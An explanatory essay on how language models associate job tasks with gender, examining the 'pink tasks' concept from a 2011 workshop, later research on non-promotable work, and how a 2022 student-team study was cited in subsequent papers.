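# Pink tasks: gender associations of job tasks in language-model output, and the limits of a feminine-or-masculine label

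## What it means for a task to be gendered, and how a language model can show it

Treude and Hata (2023), in *She Elicits Requirements and He Tests*, machine-translated the sentence "As a software engineer, she tests" from English into Finnish and back. It came back with "he tests" in all 100 runs. Finnish has one third-person pronoun, *hän*, for both women and men, so the translator had to supply a gender when translating back into English. The only clues were the job title, the task and the neighbouring sentences in the same batch.

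A *gender association* is a regular link in a model's output between a task and words or people of one gender. Interest in these associations comes partly from older research on work. Treude and Hata mention *pink tasks*, which must be timely and of a high standard, give the person doing them little development or visibility, and repeatedly fall to women. That definition is about careers, so it takes some care to connect it to word choices such as the translator's "he".

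Someone who calls a task feminine could mean that women mostly do it, that people expect women to do it, that it brings little reward, or that a language model writes "she" when describing it. These are separate claims, and evidence for one doesn't establish the others. For example, if a model writes "he" a hundred times when describing software testing, that is no evidence about who tests the software at any actual company.

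### Taking the notes in a meeting

Note-taking is a good task to try the four questions on, because researchers have come at it from several sides.

The largest source of evidence here on who does office housework is *Climate Control* (Li, Rincon and Williams, 2017), a survey of 3,093 engineers and other technical professionals. One item asked whether respondents did more "office housework" than colleagues in a comparable role with comparable seniority, and gave finding a time to meet, taking notes and planning office parties as examples. About 55 per cent of women agreed, compared with 26 per cent of white men. The gap is wide, but the measure is rough. Respondents reported on themselves, "somewhat agree" counted as agreement, and 85 per cent of the sample were women, whom the researchers reached through the Society of Women Engineers and five other organisations. The item also grouped these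 tasks together, so the answers about note-taking can't be separated from those about planning parties.

Expectations about who should do a task are harder to see than who does it, because they can persist even when someone else does the work. *Gender disparity in publication records* (2021) includes interviews with women researchers in computing and engineering. Seven of them said that people expect women, more often than men, to do administrative chores such as taking minutes. Another said that in her group the administrative staff take the notes.

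*Gender Differences in Accepting and Receiving Requests for Tasks with Low Promotability* (Babcock, Recalde and colleagues, 2017) reports a laboratory experiment on who volunteers for a task that everyone would rather leave to someone else. Students sat in anonymous groups of three and had two minutes for one of them to press a button. If nobody pressed it, each earned $1. If someone did, that person earned $1.25 and the other two earned $2 each. Over ten rounds, women pressed it 3.4 times on average and men 2.3 times. The difference disappeared when the researchers ran sessions with only women or only men in the room, which would not have happened if women had a fixed preference for volunteering. Babcock and colleagues conclude that the gap probably comes from a shared belief that women will volunteer. When they added an outsider whose job was to ask one member to volunteer, the outsider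 asked women more often.

Men and women may also differ in which tasks they say they prefer. *Group Dynamics in Inquiry-based Labs* (2023) found that at the start of the semester in physics classes, women were more likely than men to say they preferred taking notes, while men were more likely to prefer handling the equipment. Taking lab notes differs from taking meeting minutes, and students' preferences may already reflect years of other people's expectations, but it would be wrong to assume that everyone who takes notes does so under pressure.

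Whether note-taking is rewarded depends a good deal on the job. A secretary is paid partly to take notes, but a scientist who takes them loses research time. *Not yet defect-free* (2023), a review of women's position in computational materials research, lists note-taking in meetings, mentoring and report writing among the tasks less likely to count towards promotion. Babcock and colleagues call such work low in promotability, meaning that it benefits the organisation but does less for the evaluation and career of the person doing it. This definition does not refer to gender, so it applies whoever does the work.

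An item in *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) describes a board meeting that a woman runs while a man takes all the notes, then asks who the secretary was. The description points to the man, so a language model that answers "the woman" has relied on a gender association instead of the description. In *Towards Implicit Bias Detection and Mitigation in Multi-Agent LLM Interactions*, Borah and Mihalcea (2024) asked models to assign four jobs in a student project to two women and two men. They classified note-taking beforehand as stereotypically female, so their score for the project measures how closely a model's choices match a stereotype they had already specified. It cannot show whether that classification was right.

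### Stereotypes and the traits behind them

*The Multiple Dimensions of Gender Stereotypes* (Hentschel, Heilman and Peus, 2019) defines a *gender stereotype* as a generalisation about what men and women are like, usually one that many people share. It also summarises social role theory, the leading account of where stereotypes come from. Women have long done most of the routine domestic work and caring, and have tended to hold service jobs that involve dealing with people, while men have tended to hold competitive jobs that involve dealing with things. People see who does what and infer character from it, so they assume that those who care for others are caring by nature. That assumption then affects who is given caring work in future.

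Psychologists sort the resulting traits into two clusters. *Agentic* traits, such as assertiveness and independence, concern taking charge and being in control. *Communal* traits, such as helpfulness, sociability and emotional sensitivity, concern attention to other people. People stereotypically associate agentic traits with men and communal traits with women.

The agentic and communal clusters are less uniform than their names suggest. Hentschel and colleagues had 628 people in the United States describe men, women or themselves on separate scales for seven components, four agentic and three communal. Raters of both sexes still described women as more communal than men, but the agentic ratings varied by component and by the rater's sex. Women rated women as less assertive than men but equally independent and equally competent as leaders, while men rated women lower on all three. Neither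 group saw a difference in instrumental competence, roughly the ability to get things done.

A stereotype of this kind is about people. It becomes attached to a task when someone supposes that the task calls for a certain trait and that one gender has more of it. The women interviewed for *Gender disparity in publication records* said they were given administrative work because others saw them as detail-oriented and well organised. Neither trait is obviously communal. In Borah and Mihalcea's student project, language models playing the students gave similar reasons for their choices, crediting the men with logical and technical skill and the women with creativity, organisation and multitasking. The only information the models had was a name, a gender and the word "bright".

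### How a model picks up the link

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words so far. Developers train it by running it over an enormous amount of text and adjusting its internal numbers to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. Suppose that in this text the phrase "took the minutes, and then" comes before "she" seventy times and before "he" thirty times. A model that predicts well will give "she" a probability of about 0.7 after that phrase, even if no programmer wrote a rule linking women with taking minutes.

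A language model's output can be more skewed than its training text. If the training text uses "she" 70% of the time and "he" 30% for a task, a model that always picks the most likely word will write "she" every time. So the same pronoun in 100 out of 100 outputs does not mean the training text always used that pronoun.

The text also gives a skewed picture of the world. Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, cite content analyses in which men make up about three quarters of film and television characters, and they found that stories by language models come close to that proportion. The match is suggestive, but they compared the stories with published counts and did not trace them to particular training documents.

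Grammar may also affect the gender association of a task. *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (2026) found that, across twelve models, verbs had a more male association than nouns by 0.29 standard deviations, and that the difference was larger for whole phrases. The paper connects this with the stereotype of men as the ones who act. Task descriptions are mostly verb phrases, such as "tests", "fixes bugs" and "takes notes", so some of a task's male association could come from the phrasing, regardless of the work.

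### Ways of bringing an association out

Researchers cannot simply read an association off a model's billions of internal numbers, so they set up a situation in which the model has to choose one answer over another.

The easiest way to detect a gender association is to look at which pronoun the model uses. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) covers 22 models. Three of them, GPT-3.5 Turbo, LLaMA 2 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, used "she" in over 45 per cent of their completions for female-oriented occupations and "he" in under 4 per cent. For male-oriented occupations, most models used mainly "he". A variant of this method has the model translate from Finnish, whose pronouns don't mark gender.

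Another method is to have the model pick a person for each task. Borah and Mihalcea used GPT-4 to generate 111 scenarios, each with as many tasks as characters. They scored each model they tested, including GPT-4, by subtracting the share of assignments that went against stereotype from the share that followed it. GPT-4 followed the stereotype in 71 per cent of cases and reversed it in 1 per cent, for a score of 0.70; in the rest it balanced the tasks between women and men. The models are several generations old, so the figures are out of date, but the design is still useful, and it is the closest of these methods to how a manager assigns work.

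Researchers can also study a model's gender associations by asking it for a story and noting the gender of the main character. Kazemi and colleagues asked eight models, including GPT-5.1, for scripts and other media about a person doing one of 22 jobs or household activities, without mentioning gender. They also asked the models directly who most often does each activity in the user's country. The direct answers were close to those of 695 people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, but the stories shifted towards men by 0.72 points on a scale spanning four points. The shift was strongest in local languages such as Hindi and Swahili. Because a model can describe the division of labour about as its users do and still favour men in its stories, interpreting a result requires knowing which method produced it.

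Advice is the least direct of the four. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (2026), models ranked 25 employment terms by how much a job candidate should care about them. They steered women towards parental leave, childcare support and flexible hours, and men towards equity compensation and relocation. Such advice doesn't call any task male or female, so the association shows only when someone compares the advice given to women with the advice given to men.

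### Why look at tasks when there are job titles

Much of the research on gender bias in language models uses occupations such as nurse, engineer and secretary. Occupations are convenient, partly because governments publish the share of women in each. But two people with the same job title can do very different tasks, and occupational statistics don't record the difference.

The survey by Li and colleagues captures some of this, because its questions compare respondents with colleagues in similar positions. Besides the gap in office housework, 85 per cent of white men said they had the same access to desirable assignments as their colleagues, compared with 68 per cent of white women and 53 per cent of women of colour. If one engineer gets the visible project and another takes the minutes, their prospects diverge even though they have the same job title. Treude and Hata applied this idea to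 language models by opening every sentence with "As a software engineer", so that differences in the pronoun between sentences could not come from the occupation.

### Binary and graded labels

To compare tasks, a researcher needs a way to record how gendered each one is. A *binary label* marks every task as either feminine or masculine. Borah and Mihalcea, for example, labeled writing code and connecting hardware as male in their student project, and designing the user interface and taking notes as female.

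A *graded label* is a score that places a task on one or more scales. Kazemi and colleagues gave respondents five options, from "almost always done by men" to "almost always done by women", then scored the answers from −2 to +2 and averaged them by country. Secretary scored as strongly female in the United States and on the male side in India. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, the scale for employment terms runs from −10 (strongly associated with the breadwinner) to +10 (strongly associated with the caregiver).

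Researchers can turn a percentage into a label, or combine labels into a score. *Contaminated Collaboration* (Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues, 2026), a study of career-plan essays that students wrote with AI help, did both. It labelled an occupation female if women held more than 60 per cent of the jobs, male if men did, and neutral otherwise, so an occupation with 61 per cent women got the same label as one with 95 per cent. For the language of the essays, a classifier marked each sentence as either agentic or communal, and the essay's score was the proportion of agentic sentences.

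## The 2011 workshop report: pink tasks as work that brings little reward

Nicole McKenna, an Australian consultant on staff development, spoke about pink tasks at the Women in Astronomy Workshop in Sydney on 13 May 2011. A chapter of the Astronomical Society of Australia organised the workshop, and 75 people from 16 institutes registered. The organisers summarised her talk in their report, *Women in Astronomy Workshop* (Brough, Bauer and colleagues, 2011), where they call pink tasks "her notion". The workshop was mainly concerned with women leaving science. In Australia, women completed 47 per cent of research doctorates in the natural and physical sciences but made up just under 30 per cent of senior lecturers and about 12 per cent of staff above that rank.

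Brough and colleagues describe pink tasks as ones "that need to be done on time and to a high standard" but bring little substantive development or extra visibility to the person doing them. They add that McKenna had seen too many cases in which women repeatedly got these tasks and became experts in work that supported the business but did nothing for their profile or their chances of promotion.

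### Taking the definition apart

Pink tasks have to be done on time and to a high standard, unlike chores that a person can put off or rush through. These requirements help to explain why the same person ends up doing them repeatedly. A manager who needs a dataset checked properly by Friday has good reason to go back to the person who did it well last time. McKenna advised her audience not to let colleagues assume that doing a task once makes someone permanently responsible for it.

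Development and visibility are things a person can get in return for doing a task, and a pink task offers little of either. Some tasks offer one without the other. For example, someone who spends months on a hard analysis that a colleague then presents may learn a lot without being noticed.

The description mentions women only afterwards, in an observation about who gets the work. If a man checks data every week for no credit, his task has the same properties but lacks the repeated assignment to women, which is the reason for the word "pink".

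Brough and colleagues mention that McKenna gave a number of examples, but they don't list them. The closest thing to a list is her advice about choosing between two kinds of work. The behind-the-scenes work was low-level research, reviewing data and taking on extra teaching. The visible work was attending an important but difficult meeting, accepting a speaking engagement and collaborating with more senior people. She told women to choose the visible work at least half of the time.

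None of the behind-the-scenes jobs is feminine in content. Reviewing data is technical work, and low-level research differs from prestigious research mainly in rank. Teaching is the closest to a feminine stereotype, but lecturers of both sexes teach, and the problem here is the extra load. McKenna's only example with an obvious gender association is her warning, elsewhere in her advice, that women should avoid being known as "a silent (but excellent) note taker".

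The evidence for these claims was McKenna's own experience of pink tasks over many years of work. Brough and colleagues give figures for the number of women in Australian astronomy, but no survey or count of pink tasks. A consultant who has seen many workplaces may well be right about them, but she is also likely to remember the cases that fit, and the organisations that hire her are not a random sample. Her account is best read as two hypotheses, that women get more of this work and that it holds them back. Economists have since tested both, mostly using the term *non-promotable tasks* for work that Babcock and colleagues call low in promotability.

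### Who volunteers, who gets the request and who agrees

Before running their button-pressing experiment, Babcock and colleagues studied a real request for committee volunteers, which the chair of the faculty senate at a large public university emails to all faculty every year. In 2012–13 the email went to 3,271 people, and 7.0 per cent of the women volunteered, compared with 2.6 per cent of the men. The difference held after the researchers controlled for rank and field. Women were 24.7 per cent of the faculty but 37.5 per cent of the senate's committee members.

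Since 92 per cent of recipients ignored the email, these are small minorities of both sexes. The responses also can't explain why the women were keener. They might have cared more about how the university was run.

That explanation cannot apply to the laboratory task, because pressing a button has no content to care about. Women still pressed it more often in mixed sessions, and the researchers' measures of risk aversion, altruism, agreeableness and nonconformity did not account for the gap. The gap disappeared in single-sex sessions, where women averaged 2.71 presses and men 2.67. All-male groups found a volunteer in 80 per cent of rounds and all-female groups in 81 per cent, so men were evidently able to volunteer when no women were in the group.

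Babcock and colleagues then studied requests and responses separately. Eighty students played in groups of four, in which one member saw photographs of the other three and asked one of them to press the button. In mixed groups, a woman had a 39 per cent chance of being asked and a man 27 per cent, compared with the one-in-three chance each would have had if gender had made no difference. After a request, women pressed the button 76 per cent of the time and men 51 per cent. Without a request, both women and men pressed it 14 per cent of the time.

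Popular accounts usually report these results as ratios. The University of Melbourne, for example, says that women were 44 per cent more likely than men to get a request. *Women take on more 'non-promotable work' than men, hurting their careers* (Hinchliffe, 2022) wrongly attributes the requests to "male managers". In the experiment, students of both sexes made the requests, and the women preferred to ask other women at least as strongly as the men did.

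Babcock and colleagues tested whether people expect women to volunteer by having outsiders predict who had pressed the button in an earlier session. The outsiders expected women to press it more than men, but only by about two percentage points, when the real gap was eleven. That expectation looks weak as an explanation for the real gap. The researchers suggest that people may report their beliefs imperfectly, and that even a small difference in expectations could lead a group to leave the job to a woman.

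Choi, Jung and Kim (2026), in *Experience in the Same-Gender Environments and Low-Promotability Tasks*, tested whether people keep their habits from single-sex groups, where men and women behave alike, after moving to mixed ones. People who moved generally volunteered less, but the women still volunteered more than the men.

Most participants in the 2017 experiments were 18 or 19, and they were playing for a dollar or two. Office coworkers know each other and remember who said yes last time. Babcock and colleagues think this could make the difference larger, since each time someone says yes, others expect it more the next time they ask. That would produce the repetition McKenna described, but a ten-round game among students can't show that it happens.

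### Hours, projects and promotions

Lise Vesterlund, one of the 2017 researchers, gave workplace figures in an interview with Chilazi after a Harvard seminar in October 2025. At one professional services firm, women logged 200 more hours a year than men on non-promotable work, or five 40-hour weeks. At a large professional services firm in Norway, newly recruited men worked 55 more billable hours in their first year than comparable women, who logged more non-promotable hours. *Early Onset of Gendered Work Assignments* (2025), which the economist Maria Recalde presented at UC Davis, followed Norwegian MBA graduates and found a similar difference between men and women in the tasks they reported within a year of starting work.

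A gap in hours does not prove that the work harms the people who do it, because managers may give more of it to employees they already rate lower. Vesterlund described to Chilazi an experiment that avoids this problem by assigning the work at random. The workers started with the same skills on average, but those given more non-promotable tasks ended up with lower pay, worse evaluations and fewer promotions. This was mainly because managers greatly overestimated the workers with fewer such tasks. Managers overrated these workers even at the non-promotable work, and continued to do so when they had detailed performance information.

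*Gender Promotion Gaps in Knowledge Work* (Bircan, Friebel and Stahl, 2025) gives the most detailed evidence on careers in a real organisation. It uses personnel records from an international financial institution and records of 10,155 investment projects. Each project has an operational leader, who coordinates the team, deals with the client and presents the project to a committee of senior managers. The other bankers are ordinary team members. A director assigns these roles without needing anyone's approval.

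Leading one more signed project raised a junior banker's chance of promotion by 36 per cent relative to the average, while working on one as a team member had almost no effect. Junior women were less likely than junior men to be given a leadership role in any given month, by about one percentage point, or 11 per cent of the average rate. Their promotion rate was roughly a third lower, and leaving mothers out of the analysis gave a similar result. When Bircan and colleagues accounted for what each banker had achieved in each role, the promotion gap shrank by about 30 per cent.

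The women led projects as well as the men did. Their projects were as likely to reach signing, took no longer and went bad no more often. In a staff survey, the women also reported as much interest in leadership as the men did.

Among 243 new recruits who kept the same director, women under a man waited about six months longer than their male colleagues to lead a first project, while women under a woman waited no longer. Directors and recruits were not matched at random, so the researchers also looked at what happened when a team's director changed. Junior women who went from a male director to a female one gained leadership roles relative to junior men. The director's gender may not matter everywhere. Bircan and colleagues cite a study of a large European manufacturer where the manager's gender had no effect on gaps in promotion or wage growth. In the financial institution, the assignment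 gap was no longer statistically significant after 2012, when a new chief executive who wanted more women in senior posts arrived.

These findings support only part of McKenna's account. Compared with men, junior women in the institution got less of the work that senior managers saw, but not significantly more of the ordinary team roles. An employer could give women less of that visible work without giving them extra chores, and a count of who does the pink tasks would not show the problem.

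### Office housework and glue work

Two better-known terms describe much of the same work. Sheryl Sandberg and Adam Grant (2015), in an essay on the World Economic Forum's site, compare *office housework* with housework and child care at home and describe the tasks as communal. The comparison limits the term to helping people, organising things for them and clearing up afterwards. Reviewing data would not fit the term well, however little credit it earned.

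Williams and Multhaup bring *office housework* closer to McKenna's term by contrasting it with *glamour work*, which the Center for WorkLife Law (2018) explains as work that gets noticed and can lead to promotion. They also report that women engineers were 29 per cent more likely than white men to say they did more office housework than their colleagues. The figure appears to come from the survey by Li and colleagues, which found a gap of 29 percentage points, not 29 per cent. The women were about twice as likely as the white men to say so.

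The term *glue work* comes from the software industry. The engineer Tanya Reilly uses it in a talk, *Being Glue*, for the less glamorous and often less promotable work that a team needs to succeed. LeadDev's summary (2020) lists onboarding junior engineers, updating the roadmap, talking to users and noticing tasks that other people have dropped. The definition doesn't mention women, though pelayoarbues's notes on the talk record Reilly's view that women tend to do more of this work, by choice or at a manager's request. Goedecke, in *Glue work considered harmful*, introduces the idea without mentioning gender and blames the habits of "practical, naive engineers", who do what is obviously useful and then lose out to colleagues with more visible projects.

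Glue work and pink tasks differ most in how much they develop the person doing them. According to Reilly's abstract, which the newsletter Leadership in Tech (2020) reprinted, glue work builds strong technical leadership skills if someone manages it deliberately, and can limit a career if nobody does. A pink task, by definition, offers little development. Onboarding a new engineer could therefore be glue work at two companies but a pink task at only one of them.

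### The same task in another workplace

Any label based on reward depends on the employer, because employers reward different things. Babcock and colleagues asked 48 faculty members at Carnegie Mellon University how an assistant professor should spend 50 spare hours to improve the chance of promotion. Nearly 90 per cent ranked working on a research paper and giving conference talks above serving on both a curriculum committee and the faculty senate. Babcock and colleagues suggest that in industry the dividing line may be whether a task brings in revenue. Extra teaching is a poor use of time for an astronomer seeking promotion in a department that rewards research, but it might be a sensible choice at a college that rewards teaching.

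Hinchliffe judges whether work is promotable by asking whether it advances the organisation's goals, is visible and needs specialised skills. Handling a client who brings in little revenue can be non-promotable by this test, even though serving clients is the firm's business. So can making slides for someone else to present. Rank also matters, since a job that doesn't help an executive's career may be a good opportunity for a junior colleague. In Bircan and colleagues' institution, leading projects was crucial for promotion from the entry grade but did not predict promotion in the grades above.

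Employers can also change how much reward a task brings. Hinchliffe gives the example of a company that ties executives' pay to diversity goals, so that work towards those goals starts to be rewarded. An employer may also reward the same task differently depending on who does it. Jang, Regina and Allen warn that men and women may get unequal career returns from office housework, and recommend equal reward for equal performance. Where returns are unequal, a chore could help a man's career but not a woman's.

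Vesterlund told Chilazi that early in her career she was asked to join a website committee because she was "good with colors". She negotiated a place on the hiring committee instead, which was promotable work and made better use of her expertise. Both jobs were committee service, so nobody could have told from that general description which one to avoid. The remark about colours stereotyped her abilities, which is a separate issue from how little the website committee would have helped her career. McKenna's definition covers only the lack of reward, although a 2022 study of student software teams linked pink tasks to supposed feminine competencies.

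## The 2022 student-team study: the label is applied to leadership and coordination

Garcia, Liao and colleagues (2022), in *Gender Influence on Communication Initiated within Student Teams*, applied McKenna's term to software engineering students. They analysed the messages of eight project teams and found that women started most of the conversations in which somebody took the lead. In their discussion, they suggest that leadership, coordination and monitoring could count as pink tasks. Leadership is a surprising inclusion because people more often associate taking charge with men, and because leading projects got junior bankers promoted in the financial institution that Bircan and colleagues studied.

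### What the researchers counted

The teams came from a 12-week course at the University of Adelaide in 2021. Each team had eight weeks to contribute a change to an open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The lecturer explained the requirements but did not assign roles. Eight of the course's 15 teams volunteered, and 39 of their members took part, nine women and 30 men. Four of the women made up Team-5, and two worked with three men in Team-7. Teams 2, 6 and 8 each had one woman and several men, and the other three teams had only men.

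The students wrote 3,881 messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. Garcia and colleagues grouped these into *sequences*, runs of messages about one matter. In one example, a student asks whether a teammate has uploaded some changes, the teammate replies, and the first student says thanks. The researchers identified 374 sequences and recorded who opened each one and what kind of teamwork the opening message represented. As a check, three of them coded Team-1's sequences and agreed 87 per cent of the time. They had developed their coding rules on Team-1, so agreement on the other teams may have been lower.

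Most of the categories came from an existing model of teamwork. *Team leadership* meant restating the problem, starting the planning or pointing out what needed attention. *Monitoring* meant asking teammates how their tasks were going. *Coordination* covered asking a teammate to do something and passing on news, for example that the open-source project had accepted the team's code. *Help-seeking* meant asking for help with one's own task.

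Garcia and colleagues report a statistically significant difference between women and men for these four behaviours:

| Behaviour | Sequences | Opened by women | Chi-squared | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team leadership | 47 | 83% | 14.199 | 0.0008 |
| Coordination | 45 | 53% | 8.598 | 0.0136 |
| Monitoring | 23 | 70% | 21.277 | 0.00002 |
| Help-seeking | 21 | 71% | 8.547 | 0.0139 |

A chi-squared test measures how far the counts depart from what one would expect if gender and behaviour were unrelated. The p-value is the probability of a departure at least that large by chance. The other four behaviours, which included general exchanges of information and arranging meetings, showed no significant difference.

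### Most of the evidence comes from two teams

Women were 23 per cent of the participants, but they wrote more in general and opened 54 per cent of all the sequences. They opened far more than 23 per cent of the sequences for each of the four behaviours, but their share of the coordination sequences, 53 per cent, was no higher than their share overall.

This makes the published chi-squared value of 8.598 for coordination hard to explain. Comparing coordination with all the other sequences, using the published counts, gives a value close to zero. The same calculation gives about 18 for leadership, still far above the 3.84 needed for significance, but only between 2 and 3 for monitoring and for help-seeking. Using women's share of the participants as the baseline doesn't reproduce the published results either, because general communication would then be significant too, and Garcia and colleagues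 report that it wasn't.

The p-values are also puzzling because they match a test with two degrees of freedom, which a comparison of three groups would give. Garcia and colleagues describe the test only as a comparison of female and male students, and comparing two genders on whether they showed a behaviour gives one degree of freedom.

Leadership is therefore the result most worth taking seriously, but it has a different weakness. Of the 39 leadership sequences that women opened, 21 came from the two women in Team-7, 15 from the four women in Team-5, and three from the woman in Team-8. A chi-squared test assumes the sequences are independent, but a student who starts the planning one week will probably do it again the next, and her teammates will get used to it. The 47 sequences are therefore evidence about only a handful of teams. Without Team-5 and Team-7, only 11 sequences remain, and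 women opened three of them.

Team-5 also can't show how women and men divide work, because it had no men. Among the four mixed teams, the women opened all 21 leadership sequences in Team-7 and all three in Team-8, the men opened all five in Team-2, and Team-6 had no leadership sequences. The pattern in Team-7 is interesting, but it's very little evidence for a general claim.

The Slack messages also cover only part of what the teams did, since the researchers had no record of face-to-face meetings. Team-3, a team of six men, posted only 58 messages in eight weeks but had the highest average grade of the eight teams. Its members presumably organised the work outside Slack, and one of them may have led it.

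### How the label enters

The pink-task label appears near the end of the paper, in the discussion of Team-7. Garcia and colleagues write that the behaviours "could be perceived as pink tasks" and quote the 2011 definition. They "surmise" that Team-7's pattern might come from *perceived feminine competencies*, the stereotype that women are better at workplace relationships and communication. On this account, the team may have assumed that its women would lead and coordinate. They add that understanding Team-7 will take more research.

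For the stereotype, they cite Trauth, Cain and colleagues (2012), *Embracing intersectionality in gender and IT career choice research*, which belongs to a line of research into which IT skills American students consider masculine or feminine. *Millennials and Masculinity*, by Trauth, Joshi and colleagues, reports a feminine cluster of skills that included communication and teamwork, and a masculine cluster that included programming, databases and networking. A later article, *The influence of gender-ethnic intersectionality on gender stereotypes about IT skills*, used a survey of 4,046 students. This research provides evidence that students hold such beliefs, but the 2012 paper mainly argues that the beliefs vary within each gender and that researchers should also look at ethnic groups.

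The surveys in Adelaide asked students about their experience of teamwork and gender bias, but Garcia and colleagues report nothing about who Team-7's members expected to lead. The researchers also tried running an automated gender-bias detection tool on the Slack messages. The results were misleading because the tool missed some gendered terms, according to a grant report published by SIGCSE (2020), the computing-education group that funded the study.

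Other explanations fit Team-7 about as well. Garcia and colleagues suggest *peer parity*, which means being able to identify with at least one other person in the group. A woman might speak up more if another woman is in the team. The women may also have had more practice. *Gender Influence on Student Teams’ Online Communication in Software Engineering Education* (Garcia and Treude, 2025), a longer analysis of the same course, reports that the women had worked on an average of eight team projects and the men on six. Seven of the nine women were postgraduates, compared with 14 of the 30 men. The women in Team-5 opened 15 leadership sequences with no men in the team to leave the work to them.

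### Whether the work was unrewarded

McKenna's definition depends on what a person gets from doing a task. Garcia and colleagues did not measure this in 2022, but some details in the 2025 paper are relevant.

In this study, leading and monitoring a team on Slack was not obviously low-visibility work. The lecturer marked each student's Slack communication individually, for 20 per cent of the course grade, and judged both how often students wrote and how good the messages were. Teammates noticed the work too, since only three of the 47 leadership sequences and one of the 23 monitoring sequences got no response.

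One woman's messages in Team-7 make a stronger case for the label. She asked the whole team to update their progress, asked again and suggested a meeting, and then addressed two of the men by name. Most projects need someone to do this, and in some workplaces that person may get no credit for it. Tanya Reilly's term *glue work* would also fit. But the study's categories group this kind of work with starting the planning and defining the problem, two things that managers in many jobs look for in a future team leader.

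Garcia and Treude also studied how the sequences ended. Women wrote 73 per cent of the replies that kept a conversation on its subject and 73 per cent of the messages that returned to a subject after a lapse, and both differences were significant. More than half of each kind of message came from Team-5. Garcia and Treude interpret this as extra effort, which is plausible because repeating a request takes more work than ignoring one.

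Their claim that men responded more slowly is weaker. It rests on 24 replies that took an hour or longer. Men wrote 79 per cent of these but made up 77 per cent of the participants, and the difference was not significant.

Pink tasks are also supposed to contribute little to development, and the students' marks give some evidence on this. Garcia and Treude found no relationship across teams between the number of messages and the average grade, excluding the mark for communication. Team-5 wrote 1,454 messages and averaged 83.1 per cent, slightly below Team-3, which wrote 58 messages. Women scored higher than men on an essay reflecting on the project (87.2 per cent against 80.0) and slightly lower on a quiz.

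Garcia and Treude report a significant link between students' quiz marks and their communication marks, and suggest that communicating may have deepened their understanding of software development. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test they used can't support this, because it only checks whether one set of paired scores tends to be higher than the other. One set of marks can be much higher than the other even if the students who do well in one don't tend to do well in the other.

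They also suggest that monitoring the project may have helped the women understand what completing it involved, and so write better essays. This is hard to reconcile with the pink-task label, which the 2025 paper repeats in almost the same words as the 2022 one. If monitoring taught the women something useful, it helped them develop, which a pink task by definition does not do.

### Other student teams

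A Danish study of a larger class found a different division of work. *Gender Differences in the Group Dynamics of Smaller CS1 Project Groups*, by Westh, Inie and colleagues, followed 138 first-year students through a four-week programming project in 2021. Teachers randomly assigned them to 46 groups of three. Half the groups had one woman and two men, and the other half had only men. Afterwards, students rated their own share of eight tasks from 1 ("I did nothing") to 5 ("I did everything").

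In the mixed groups, 15 women and 34 men answered. The women reported doing more of the analysis and design and more of the report corrections, while the men reported doing more of the backend development, the part of a program that users don't see. Women and men reported doing about the same amount of project management, the listed task closest to leadership and coordination.

Westh and colleagues summarise this as women doing more non-technical tasks. That summary counts analysis and design as non-technical, which is debatable, since students doing that task had to work out how the program would be structured. The researchers also chose not to correct for running many tests, because they were looking for hypotheses. The simplest correction for eight tests would lower the threshold to about 0.006. The smallest p-value was 0.0088, so none of the differences would be statistically significant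 after that correction.

One of their hypotheses is that the women volunteered for tasks of low promotability or that others asked them to do these. Correcting the report is a good candidate for such a task, because the report has to be right by the deadline but correcting it teaches a beginner little about programming. However, the survey didn't record who asked whom, and the women's exam grades were not significantly different from the men's.

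In the Danish groups, though, five of the 15 women were dissatisfied with the group and project, compared with none of the 34 men. In Adelaide, 38 of the 39 students said they felt included, but most of those teams had chosen their own members, and all of them had volunteered for the study.

The proportion of women in a team may also affect which tasks they do. *The Role of Team Composition in Agile Software Development Education*, a study of 240 students in 40 teams, found that women did more of the design and men more of the programming, but that women did more programming in teams with a higher proportion of women. A fixed label for programming would not capture this variation. Studying it properly requires many teams, and *Women's Participation in Student Software Development Teams* (2026) uses data from 85 teams, collected over seven years. It measures female leadership and women's technical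 roles separately, rather than putting leadership in a general category of non-technical work.

### What later papers made of the label

Christoph Treude co-wrote both the 2022 study and the 2023 translation experiment. In the introduction to the 2023 paper, Treude and Hata write that Garcia and colleagues "discovered" that pink tasks were often assigned to female students. The following year, Barclay and Sami considered using pink tasks to classify the experiment's 56 task descriptions in *Investigating Markers and Drivers of Gender Bias in Machine Translations*. *Once Upon a Team* (Parziale, Voria and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the 2023 results without the term but still divides tasks into two groups.

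| Paper | Wording | What the wording describes |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia and colleagues, 2022 | Behaviours that "could be perceived as pink tasks" | Kinds of message that students chose to send |
| Treude and Hata, 2023 | Pink tasks "often assigned to female students" | Who received work from others |
| Barclay and Sami, 2024 | Tasks "said to be associated with 'perceived feminine competencies'" | The tasks themselves |
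| Parziale and colleagues, 2026 | "supportive tasks with women and technical tasks with men" | Associations in a language model |

Treude and Hata present a suggestion as a finding. They also describe the work as assigned, but in Adelaide the lecturer assigned no roles and nobody recorded whether teammates did. "Often" also overstates the evidence, since the original passage singles out one team with two women.

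Leadership was the behaviour with the clearest result in the 2022 study, and one of the three that Garcia and colleagues thought people might perceive as pink. But readers of the introduction will probably picture pink tasks as quite unlike leadership, because the mention of pink tasks comes right after the finding that developers associate technical leadership with men.

Barclay and Sami describe the 2022 study in two ways. Their review of earlier work says the women in the teams "were more communicative and exhibited greater teamwork", which is fairly close to the data. When they classify tasks, they refer to pink tasks "identified by" Garcia and colleagues and connect these tasks with feminine competencies. In the 2022 paper, those competencies were a possible reason why two women in one team had ended up doing certain work. Barclay and Sami's classification makes them a property of the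 work itself, regardless of who does it or what that person gains from it.

It's hard to see how anyone could have carried out that classification. Garcia and colleagues named three behaviours from a chat channel and gave no list of software tasks. A researcher would need to know how a particular employer rewards "submits changes" to decide whether it is pink in McKenna's sense, and would need to ask people about their stereotypes to decide whether it calls for feminine competencies. The two answers might well differ. Barclay and Sami rejected the classification, partly because it would put every task into one of two groups.

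Parziale and colleagues' summary has even less to do with reward, since a supportive task can be well paid and a technical one can be thankless. Leadership does not fit clearly into either category. But the loose citation does not affect the translation experiment, because Treude and Hata took their 56 task descriptions from earlier research by Masood and colleagues, and the pronouns in the translations do not depend on what happened in Team-7.

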